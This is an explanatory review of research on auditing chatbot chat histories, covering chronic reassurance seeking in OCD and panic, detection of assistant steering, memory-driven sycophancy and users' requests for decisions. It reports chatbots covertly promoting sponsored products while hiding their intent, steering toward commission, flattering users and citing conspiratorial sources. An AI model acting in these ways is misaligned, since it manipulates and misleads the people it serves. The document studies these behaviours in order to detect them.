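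His thirty good answers would have an excellent average score and no drift within any conversation, so only the dates and the repeated question could show a problem.

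## Detecting chronic reassurance

Thirty accurate answers about a fluttering heart can keep a worry going. The cycle starts with a frightening thought, such as "this flutter is a heart attack". The person asks someone who should know, hears that it is probably harmless and feels better. Soon the doubt returns, often in a slightly different form, and the person asks again.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed 20 patients in Britain, ten with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Sixteen sought reassurance every day and found it hard to resist. Both groups said the relief soon faded. One patient described leaving the doctor's consulting room relieved and immediately thinking of something else to ask.

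Excessive reassurance seeking means going to someone who may have information that relieves a threat, in order to feel more certain of being safe. Support seeking means asking for encouragement or help to cope with the distress. For example, "Is it my heart?" is a request for reassurance, while "I'm frightened, help me get through the next hour" is a request for support.

Reassurance also gives the other person some of the responsibility for preventing harm, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, and it prevents people from finding out that the feared event would not have happened even without reassurance. If the man asks every time his heart flutters and nothing bad ever follows, he may come to believe that he is safe only because he asked.

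### Why therapists limit reassurance

In exposure and response prevention, the standard treatment for OCD, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues explain that patients learn by predicting a disaster, staying uncertain and seeing that it doesn't happen. An answer that arrives in seconds ends the uncertainty too early. Relatives get tired of answering, but a chatbot will usually answer the same question, reworded, as often as the patient likes. No study has yet shown that reassurance from AI interferes with this learning. The argument is based on comparing chatbots to relatives whose constant answers often make symptoms worse.

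Simply refusing to answer can backfire. All of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's patients typically became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and most kept asking or found someone else to ask. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They suggest helping patients seek support instead of reassurance, although seven of the ten with health anxiety couldn't think of a time when they had.

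Reassurance is often appropriate. Karr (2026) points out in *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* that everyone needs it once in a while and that it can help people move on. Someone with a new symptom or a confusing test result needs information, and perhaps a doctor.

The same information can also affect two people differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health answers from chatbots, cites a 2016 finding that people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. A detector therefore has to examine what a person does after getting an adequate answer, not just count questions.

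### Accounts from an OCD forum

For *Reassurance Robots*, Grace Barkhuff searched a Reddit forum about OCD for "AI" or "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 of the posts that Reddit ranked as most relevant. Of these, 35 described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it will destroy the world, 31 described compulsions that involved using it, and 38 covered other matters, including warnings not to use ChatGPT for reassurance. Some posts fell into more than one category.

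People compulsively asked the chatbot for reassurance, confessed things to hear that they had done nothing wrong, or had it make decisions for them. One person now took their worries to ChatGPT instead of bothering friends with them, and thought this had led the friends to believe the person was better. Another developed new obsessions from the AI answers that appear automatically in web searches.

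Chatbots sometimes interrupted the cycle too. One user's chatbot eventually refused to keep reassuring them. Another user wrote that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of a spiral, though a continuing cycle would also bring short-term relief.

These posts show that both things happen but not how often. Barkhuff coded them alone, relied on what people wrote about themselves and had no chat logs. The paper dates the data collection to January 2025 yet includes seven posts from 2026, so the correct date is probably January 2026.

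### Three years of panic and ChatGPT

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) draws on both sides of a user's conversations and on evidence about his life outside them. Pan, a researcher in his twenties with panic disorder, studied his own use of ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. He searched his history for terms such as "palpitations" and found 87 conversations about panic and related health concerns. The paper counts each message as a turn, so the 3,328 turns it reports are roughly 1,660 exchanges. Pan combined the chats with diaries, health records and interviews with people who knew him, and reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms.

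Pan then classified 792 of ChatGPT's replies. In 636 of them, one of five roles clearly predominated.

| Role | What the reply mainly did | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Gave a possible reason for a symptom | 207 |
| Safety checker | Assessed whether he needed outside help | 155 |
| Reassurance provider | Tried to ease immediate fear | 114 |
| Interrupter of compulsive self-checking | Pointed out the checking and proposed a stop | 97 |
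| Action guide | Suggested something to do, such as slower breathing | 63 |

ChatGPT therefore challenged the checking almost as often as it reassured him. In ten cases, though, the next reply with a clear role after a challenge went back to explaining or reassuring.

In one conversation, Pan felt dizzy, had a blood pressure of 150/90 and feared he might die suddenly. ChatGPT told him the number alone was not an emergency and asked about warning signs. He measured again, got nearly 160 and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. The interruption came next, when ChatGPT advised him not to keep checking just to see the number fall.

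Half an hour after he began measuring, Pan reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed to the word "finally", suggested that he was treating a normal number as permission to calm down, and told him to stop there. Pan then disclosed for the first time that he had measured more than 30 times in that half hour and asked whether this was compulsive. ChatGPT replied that it resembled anxious reassurance seeking and told him to stop and follow his doctor's advice on when to measure.

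The condensed, published excerpt contains only three readings. If Pan hadn't mentioned the others, a reader would have seen about a tenth of the checking. His records don't show whether he stopped checking afterwards.

Other replies gave him more to check. After he took a prescribed sedative during an attack in May 2024, ChatGPT listed its serious reactions, and he began watching for them just as the original panic was easing. In January 2026, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within certain ranges for 48 to 72 hours. When he asked whether it was stable now, ChatGPT said it was, but replaced those criteria with a new set in the same reply.

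Some explanations had lasting benefits. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can make the hands and feet numb, and Pan doesn't recall numbness troubling him after autumn 2025. The same conversation included unsafe advice about breathing into a paper bag.

The chats alone would have given a misleading history. Pan used ChatGPT in 31 of the 43 episodes, so an audit of his chats would have missed the other 12 (28%). The last message in a chat could also be misleading about what he did next. The May 2024 excerpt ends with ChatGPT telling him to seek emergency care, but other records show that he took his sedative and didn't go to hospital.

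Over the three years, his full panic attacks became much less frequent, and he called friends and family less often during attacks. Without other evidence, fewer calls could mean that he was recovering or that, like the person on the OCD forum, he had moved his requests to ChatGPT. Pan describes some of both. He often tried ChatGPT first, but he also felt more able to cope and kept in touch with people when he was struggling. He had medication and counselling for most of that time, so the study can't show what ChatGPT contributed.

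Pan and colleagues propose three aims for chatbots that people use during panic:

- **Fit** means advice the person can use in their current state. In one attack, Pan could read a breathing instruction and type a reply but couldn't control his breathing.
- **Closure** means helping the person to stop checking or asking. They suggest that chatbots avoid routinely ending replies with a request for another symptom or reading.
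- **Continuity** means that useful explanations and human support remain available when symptoms return.

None of these has been validated as a measure yet. Pan was the only coder, and his co-authors never inspected the private chats, so nobody knows whether a second person would have classified the replies the same way.

### Attempts to detect it automatically

No study from 2026 appears to have automatically detected reassurance seeking across one person's real chat history, but two did something close. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations. In one cluster, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges per conversation. The method can therefore detect repeated requests in real chats, although these were requests for wording, not for reassurance about a fear. Privacy restrictions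 limited the analysis to single conversations, so it would miss someone who asks once a day in a new chat.

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested a model judge on Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 read about 1,900 posts that contained phrases such as "please reassure me" and identified 959 as reassurance seeking. To count, a post had to describe a perceived threat and show at least one further sign:

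- a demand for certainty
- continued asking despite earlier reassurance
- a request to have a judgment confirmed
- a spiral into worst cases.

Wang excluded genuine requests for new information, pure venting and open-ended deliberation.

Three people labelled 100 of the posts. GPT-5.4 agreed with each of them (kappa of 0.775 to 0.896) about as well as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the keyword search had already selected likely posts, and about half of them qualified. Far fewer messages would qualify in an ordinary chat history, so a larger share of the flags would be false. Reddit posters also tend to explain the background, for example that a doctor has already said it's fine, while the same person might ask a chatbot only "is this normal?"

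Fears about outside dangers and health were the easiest to recognise. Among the posts it identified, GPT-5.4 gave one of its two highest confidence ratings to 91% of those about outside dangers and 80% of those about health. The figure was only 47% for posts about relationships, where people often mixed a request for reassurance with a practical question.

Judging the chatbot's replies for signs of harm is unlikely to work as a substitute. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated five conditions, including psychosis and depression, and the replies were least concerning for OCD.

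### A worked detector

The following detector is an illustration that nobody has tested. It works on a complete history, one fear at a time.

1. **Find the requests.** A model judge marks each message in which the user asks to hear that a feared thing is not so. It records the fear, any new information and any mention of having asked before.
2. **Group them by fear.** Requests belong together if the user fears the same outcome each time, whatever the wording.
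3. **Count the repeats.** A request is a repeat if an earlier reply answered it adequately and the user has reported nothing new since. Asking again after a vague or wrong answer doesn't count. A clinician should check a sample of the answers that the judge considers adequate.
4. **Measure the gaps.** The auditor records the time between requests and whether it is getting shorter.
5. **Look for stopping points.** An example is "you don't need to check this again unless you faint or have pain at rest". The auditor notes whether the user came back before any such thing happened.

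The fifth step matters because chatbots differ. Wang sent 360 of the Reddit posts to four models and had GPT-5.4 score the replies. GPT-5.4 kept the user engaged in further analysis or discussion in 91% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69%, Qwen-3.6-27B in 3% and Gemma-4-31B in 1%. But Qwen and Gemma gave excessive certainty in more than 95% of replies. Claude pointed out the reassurance-seeking pattern most often, in 38% of its replies. Each reply responded to a single message, and GPT-5.4 judged its own replies along with the others.

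Two invented users, Ruth and Tom, each ask 24 questions about their hearts in eight weeks. Ruth has just learned that she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and is starting medication. Tom has had a normal heart examination but can't stop worrying.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about the heart | 24 | 24 |
| First request, or new information | 20 | 4 |
| Asked again after an unclear answer | 1 | 1 |
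| Repeats after an adequate answer | 3 | 19 |
| Typical gap in weeks 1–4 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Typical gap in weeks 5–8 | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Replies with a stopping point | 9 | 9 |
| Came back before the stated condition arose | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Suppose two users, Ruth and Tom, send an assistant the same number of questions. Ruth asks about a new drug, then a side effect, then a test result, and asks less often as she learns. Tom keeps returning to one fear, and by the second month he asks about it several times in an evening. A simple count would treat them alike, but a rule that flags anyone who repeats a question about one fear at least ten times, with less and less time between repeats, would flag only Tom. The threshold of ten is arbitrary. Because false alarms add up over a long history, an auditor would have to set the threshold using the histories of people who came to no harm.

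### What the log cannot settle

The detector would have missed Pan's blood-pressure checking. Almost all his messages included a new reading or symptom, so the third step would have found few or no repeats. An auditor could decide that readings people take themselves don't count as new information. But if Ruth's doctor had asked her to measure her pulse twice a day, the detector might then flag her for following instructions. Unless she mentioned the plan in a chat, the auditor couldn't tell planned monitoring from compulsive checking.

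Tom could also be ill. Neither his fear nor a normal examination in March rules out heart disease in May. Pan's psychiatrist warned that anyone recommending this kind of chatbot support more widely should first consider age, existing conditions and especially the risk of heart disease. A flag means that Tom keeps asking after adequate answers, so the auditor can't use it to judge whether he has heart disease.

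Some requests for reassurance don't look like requests. One of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's patients would pretend a tap was behaving oddly so that somebody else would look at it and share the responsibility. Armstrong's patient Hailey asked ChatGPT "Are you just saying that?", seeking reassurance about its earlier reassurance without mentioning the original fear. A judge that reads each message alone would probably miss both.

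Thanks and expressions of relief don't help much in detecting chronic reassurance either. All ten of the OCD patients in the British interviews said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. A user may be seeking reassurance chronically whether or not they write "thank you, that helps."

The general tone of a history is also weak evidence of how someone is doing. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) tried to identify people who scored above a common cut-off on a depression questionnaire. Its best classifier, based on the users' own language, scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

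The gaps can change for several reasons. Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day while applying to graduate school or going through a breakup, and could go days without it in calmer periods. If Tom's questions stop in week nine, he may have recovered or started asking his wife instead. Zaboski and colleagues warn that patients who can't get reassurance from AI may turn to search engines, forums or relatives.

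The log shows when a conversation ended but not why, so one suggestion is to ask the user how they knew when to stop. Someone using a chatbot for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. For example, Ruth might say that she stopped once she knew what to do about a missed dose, and Tom that he stopped when he finally felt calm.

For someone like Tom, the audit could become another thing to check. Zaboski and colleagues raise this risk for patients who set up a chatbot to refuse reassurance and then keep testing whether the setting works. Tom could rerun the detector every night for reassurance that he isn't compulsive. It may be safer for him to go through the results with a therapist, at intervals they agree in advance.

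## Detecting who steers the conversation

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his fluttering heart, and it ends its answer with "Would you like a list of symptoms to watch for?" He says yes, reads the list and spends the evening checking himself for each one. To show that an assistant steered someone, an auditor needs evidence that the assistant proposed a direction, that the person took it up, and that their behaviour changed afterwards.

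A chat log contains every proposal the assistant made. It shows whether the user accepted one only if he replied, and what he did later only if he mentioned it. This log would contain "yes please" but nothing about what he did that evening.

Shopping conversations can record an assistant's suggestions without showing whether the user acted on them. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 such conversations, mostly about hotels and travel, from the database of a company that helps brands track how AI assistants present them. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52. Only 18 contained any later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase. An AI assistant labelled the conversations and nobody checked its labels, but the difference between 52 and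 zero is too large for labelling errors to explain.

The suggestions may still have had an effect. In a July 2026 survey that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. If each shopping conversation has a 2% chance of leading to such a purchase, a user who has 40 of them has about a 55% chance of making at least one. So most users could have bought something on a chatbot's advice even if very few conversations led to a purchase.

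### Suggestions and uptake in 300 people's histories

Karnam and colleagues studied proposals and uptake in the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users recruited on Prolific. Participants obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access and received $5 for donating their conversations, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. About 61% were men, and 63% were under 35.

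The histories contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns. The researchers left out months with too few active users, so their results cover about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025.

GPT-4o labelled each ChatGPT reply together with the user's next message. A reply counted as an attempt to steer if it ended with a follow-up question or a request for information. The user followed the attempt by accepting the offer or supplying the information. A conversation of any length counted as steered if the user followed at least one suggestion. The researchers excluded single-turn conversations because they have no later message to examine.

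This definition of steering includes some harmless exchanges and leaves out some important ones. If someone asks for help with a tax form and ChatGPT asks which country they live in, answering counts as being steered. But if ChatGPT says "You should leave him" in the middle of a reply, that doesn't count, even if the user follows the advice that night.

Participants followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of turns and received one but didn't follow it in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the other 57.1%. Participants therefore followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. They followed at least one suggestion in 30.1% of conversations and received suggestions but followed none in 30.2%. The other 39.7% of conversations contained no suggestions.

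To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 262 turns from 50 conversations, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o matched the final labels 75% of the time. Karnam and colleagues regard this as close to the human agreement they report, 83.4%, but that figure is a kappa and the 75% is raw accuracy. If each label was as common in the sample as in the full dataset, chance agreement would be about 42%. The humans would then have agreed on about 90% of turns, and GPT-4o's kappa would be about 0.57, so people were clearly better at this task than GPT-4o.

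The share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion rose from about 11% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. According to the paper, conversations without suggestions remained the majority throughout, which would mean that users declined every suggestion in almost none of the conversations. That statement probably refers to turns, which the accompanying chart shows, rather than conversations.

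Over the same period, the share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion in a given month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025, and the share who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%. Users followed a suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, compared with 25.3% of those where ChatGPT acted as an adviser. But 43% of companion conversations were role-play, in which answering questions like "Do you open the door?" is part of the game.

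About 60% of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from the assistant contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which the user declined. Some of that difference comes from how steering is defined, because a user who answers "How old are you?" follows a suggestion and discloses personal data in the same message.

### What the rise does and doesn't mean

Longer conversations would raise the share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion, even if nothing else changed. If a user follows a suggestion in 5.7% of turns, the chance of at least one is 11% in a two-turn conversation and about 50% in a twelve-turn one. Length alone would therefore explain the whole rise only if conversations became about six times as long. Conversations with suggestions did get longer after GPT-4o's release, but a sixfold increase seems unlikely when the average across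 the whole dataset is six turns.

False alarms add up in the same way. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 5% of turns as followed, 46% of twelve-turn conversations would count as steered even if users had followed nothing.

Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering leads to deeper and longer conversations. That may be true, but followed suggestions and longer conversations would be correlated even if suggestions never kept anyone talking. A suggestion counts as followed only if the conversation continues, and a longer conversation has more chances to include a followed suggestion.

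A more important explanation for a rise in followed suggestions is that ChatGPT began making more of them. Suppose a user always accepts 40% of suggestions. If ChatGPT makes a suggestion in 20% of turns, she follows one in 8% of turns. If an update raises the suggestion rate to 60%, she follows one in 24% of turns, although she is no more compliant than before. An auditor should therefore report how often the assistant makes suggestions separately from how often the user accepts them. If the suggestion rate jumps when the model changes, the company's product is the likely cause. If the acceptance rate rises, the user may have become more trusting, or the suggestions more useful.

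Even a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean harm, since a user who says yes fifty times to "Shall I put this in a table?" is only accepting help with formatting. A better codebook would separate clarifying questions and offers to continue a task from suggestions about what the user should believe or do outside the chat. It would also record who first raised the idea. If a user asks "Should I resign?", she has asked for a verdict, so the assistant didn't introduce that direction on its own by answering.

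The codebook could also include a measure of how hard the assistant tries to persuade the user. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) catalogues the persuasive techniques that five models used in everyday conversations where people wouldn't expect persuasion.

### Looking for steering in one direction

Many small suggestions matter more if they all point the same way. To check for this, an auditor picks one question, such as whether a user should leave her job, and labels each relevant suggestion as favoring leaving, staying or neither. The auditor then looks for any view the user expressed before the assistant gave its own.

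Suppose a user, Nadia, receives 40 suggestions about her job in three months, of which 28 point toward leaving and 4 toward staying. If she began by writing that she wanted to stay, the assistant was pushing against her stated view. If she began with "I can't stand it here", it may have been agreeing with her, which is closer to sycophancy. If her employer had stopped paying her, 28 suggestions to leave might be good advice. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the count alone, and so needs to know what the assistant would have suggested in other circumstances.

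Experiments can supply that comparison by promoting randomly chosen products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people who weren't steered would pick one about 20% of the time. Participants picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when using a search engine that gave those books favourable placement, and 61.2% of the time when using a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

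Most participants didn't notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce its effect. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, participants' accuracy in detecting it fell below 10%. Asking users whether they felt steered would therefore miss most such cases.

Sales figures wouldn't show whether an assistant is steering users either, since they can rise because it finds better matches or because it favours products that pay more commission. *TourMart* (2026) tests an AI travel agent in pairs of runs with the same holiday package and traveller, and uses the difference in acceptance between the two runs to measure steering toward commission. With one model reading the agent's messages, the difference was 7.7 percentage points.

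### Replaying prompts with and without the history

An auditor can't randomise what an assistant told Nadia last year, but can replay her old prompts through the model, running each one several times with her history or memory and several times without. If the answers favour leaving only when the model has her history, the history is responsible. If they favour leaving in both cases, the cause is the model's default or the wording of the prompt.

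In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with real people's histories but new prompts. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" They adapted the descriptions from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, so a reply that found no fault with the user counted as sycophantic.

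Each model answered without any history, with a student's real history, and with a memory profile that condensed this history into notes.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
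| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers also tried conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the apparent effect of a real history therefore came from having a long text before the question. Llama's numbers are doubtful because it produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, which the researchers had to drop.

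The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's history. An auditor could test this by keeping the instruction and replacing the profiles with irrelevant text.

The students also rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved closer to the student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A replay would show this as a political lean caused by the history, although the assistant was leaning toward what the user already believed. To interpret the lean, the auditor has to know the user's initial views.

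Replaying the raw chats can give a very different result from replaying the stored notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a question that this belief would lead them to answer wrongly. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the full chat, and in 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medicine, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

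The notes tended to keep the user's belief and lose the assistant's correction. They did keep explicit retractions. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Someone reading the full chat would see the correction in either case and might assume the assistant still had it months later. If an assistant worked from notes, the auditor should therefore reconstruct them as far as the export allows and replay them.

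*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) offers a good template for testing political direction. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the models received the same ten search results, and only a short memory about the user varied. The results included left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources and one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory. The control memory, that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect.

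When the assistant had a memory that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted those sources to the right, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one once every five answers. For a Democrat, the shift to the left was small and could have been due to chance.

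Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. It caused a similar shift to the right and increased how often models cited the false or conspiratorial article by an average of 6.3 points. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them.

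All six models favoured left-leaning sources even without a memory. A replay without memory therefore shows how far the assistant moved from its default, which may itself lean one way. Hagar also measured only which sources the models cited, so the experiment can't show whether readers would change their minds.

Replays can also miss influence in long histories, because earlier replies may have shaped the user's later prompts. If the assistant convinced Nadia in March that her job was hopeless, she may ask in June how to hand in her notice. The model will help her resign with or without her history, so replaying the June prompt won't reveal the March influence. The auditor should therefore start with her earliest prompts about the job. If the company has retired the model she used in March, a replay can only show what a different model would do.

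### Observing what people do afterwards

Learning whether a user's views or actions changed requires asking the user. *Tailored to you* describes a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships and reported each day how willing they were to follow its advice. Their willingness rose over the sessions in all groups, including the one whose chatbot had no memory. So if Nadia follows more advice after six months, the reason may be her familiarity with the assistant rather than its memory of her.

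On the first day, participants with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice, even in the group whose chatbot was meant to use memories of earlier sessions. That chatbot had no memories yet, so the researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing later actions in ordinary life. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It detected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompted the user for a rating. If the user later opened an email that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension prompted them to give a second rating and say whether the conversation had influenced their decision. Such an email is weak evidence that the user acted, but it gives the researchers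 an opportunity to ask.

The extension captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They lowered their trust rating in 32 cases and raised it in 8. The change was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it may be due to chance, because the researchers tested several other ratings and all 71 pairs came from only eight people.

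A chat log can leave out how a user acted on an answer and whether she later changed her mind about it. One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to her colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy no longer existed. Neither her email nor her change of mind appeared in the chat.

Participants also reported each day how much the assistant had influenced their thinking, how much they agreed with it and whether they had acted on its recommendations. Agreement and action stayed high even when perceived influence fell. Participants may have been carrying out plans they already had, with the assistant's approval, or they may have been influenced without noticing, like most of the people who chose books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

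The check-ins can't separate these explanations because people answered them only afterwards. They may also have changed the behaviour they were measuring. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of the assistant's flattery and more critical of its feedback.

A user could improve on this by writing down their intentions before opening the chat and again the next day. Suppose Nadia does this for ten conversations about her job. The assistant suggests leaving in eight of them, and after most of those eight she is more inclined to leave than before. She isn't more inclined to leave after the other two. The auditor would then have some evidence for all three steps, although a bad day at work could have prompted both the conversation and the change of mind.

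## Showing people how often they ask the assistant to decide

When Nadia asks "Should I resign?", she is requesting a verdict, so the assistant doesn't need to steer her toward one. She may have little idea how often she makes such requests. In a study published in September 2026, Cheng and colleagues counted them in 52 people's chat histories and showed each person the result.

The study calls handing a judgment over to the assistant an oracle-style request, after oracles such as the one at Delphi. People who toss a coin to make a decision often learn most from their own reaction to how it lands, while a chatbot's confident, specific answer leaves them less to work out. This argument motivated the study, but the study didn't test it.

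The codebook has four oracle-style roles, each with an alternative that leaves the judgment to the user.

| Oracle-style role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
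| Decision-maker | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Can you make my email more concise" |

The codebook counts only explicit requests, so it assigns no role to "I am feeling sad", while a request for "a good place to start" makes the assistant a Strategist. It excludes factual questions, fiction and business writing. The man who asks whether a fluttering heart is dangerous is probably asking a factual question, and if so, the count would omit all thirty of his requests.

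Some of the categories differ only slightly. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as a request for an Interpreter and "List common reasons for procrastination" as one for a Contextualizer, though a chatbot might well answer both with the same list.

### How reliable the labels are

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each user message with one of the eight roles or "not applicable". Two of the researchers' expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages. Gemini agreed with them at kappas of 0.67 and 0.71, and they agreed with each other at 0.67, so Gemini did about as well as a person.

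Interpreter was the least reliable of the seven labels that each had 30 messages in the sample. One annotator upheld 9 of the 30 and the other 14, whereas each upheld 27 of 30 Evaluator labels. Contextualizer and Deliberator had only 3 and 6 messages, too few to assess their reliability. The judge seems to have reacted to the topic. It gave the Interpreter label to a question about whether a relationship would improve, but both annotators called the question a request for a prediction, which belongs under Evaluator.

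Mistaking one oracle-style role for another doesn't affect the total, but the annotators judged that 9 to 12 of the 30 Interpreter messages weren't oracle-style. Across the four oracle-style roles, each annotator agreed that 94 of 120 messages (78%) were oracle-style. The annotators can't have checked the judge on the donated histories, because the researchers didn't keep that text.

### From export to charts

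Cheng and colleagues recruited English-speaking Americans on Prolific who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified, but 87 of those dropped out, leaving 52 who finished the study. Those 52 were presumably more comfortable than most with uploading their chats, and may also have been more curious about their own habits.

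Participants first ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. They then requested their export and came back with the file a day or more later. The tool extracted the messages in the participant's browser, and the study's server passed them to Google's Gemini service for labelling.

The tool then led the participant through five screens:

1. the subjects they discussed, such as work, relationships and health
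2. how their main subjects had changed over time
3. how their personal questions divided between "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", in each subject
4. how that division had changed over time
5. the most common roles and subjects within each kind of request.

The charts included examples from the participants' own messages, so anyone who doubted a label could see what it referred to. At the end, participants downloaded a file of labels, timestamps and totals, which they could read before deciding whether to send it to the researchers.

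Cheng and colleagues call the tool privacy-preserving, which is true of the data the researchers receive. The server processed the text in memory without saving it, but it sent every message to a commercial service run by Google. Someone who had confided only in ChatGPT was therefore sharing the same information with Google, whose terms determine how long it keeps a copy. The researchers told participants about this before they uploaded anything. Anyone who finds this unacceptable would need a judge that runs on their own computer.

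### How the requests changed

The 52 histories contain 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The judge classified 30,645 of them, or 22%, as personal questions with one of the eight roles. Within individuals, the odds that such a question was oracle-style rose 40% a year.

The odds of an Interpreter request rose 76% a year and those of a Decision-maker request rose 24%, while those of a Strategist request fell 19%. Interpreter, the fastest-rising of the three, was also the label that annotators upheld least often. If people simply began to talk about their relationships more, a judge that is influenced by the topic would report more Interpreter requests.

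A user's oracle-style share could also rise just because she asks about different things. In two public collections of chats that Cheng and colleagues labelled, more than 90% of questions about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle-style, compared with about half of the questions about choosing an action or writing to someone. Suppose the rates are 90% and 50%, and the first kind grows from a quarter of a user's questions to half. Her oracle-style share rises from 60% to 70%, an odds ratio of 1.56, although she asks each kind of question the same way as before.

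The move from Strategist to Decision-maker is better evidence of a real change because both roles concern choosing what to do, but this move is less clear in the two most recent years. As a share of all messages, Decision-maker requests showed no significant within-person change in either work or relationships, while the odds of an Evaluator request nearly doubled each year in both.

Oracle-style requests also didn't clearly grow as a share of all messages. The raw share rose from 7.3% in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, but the earliest period has only 82 messages from three people, so the 7.3% represents about six requests.

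### What people remembered

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Random guesses among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers.

Participants underestimated their use of oracle-style roles more often than their use of the alternatives. When an oracle-style role was among a person's three most frequent, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles. As a group, participants ranked Decision-maker third, though it was first in the logs, and Deliberator second, though it was second to last. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the last six months, the period the survey had asked about.

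Some of this gap probably comes from the survey's wording, which described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." If Nadia looks up notice periods before deciding whether to resign, she could honestly tick that box, but the judge would treat her question as factual and give it no role. The overused Interpreter label would also make the logs look more oracle-style than they were. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the roles differently from the judge.

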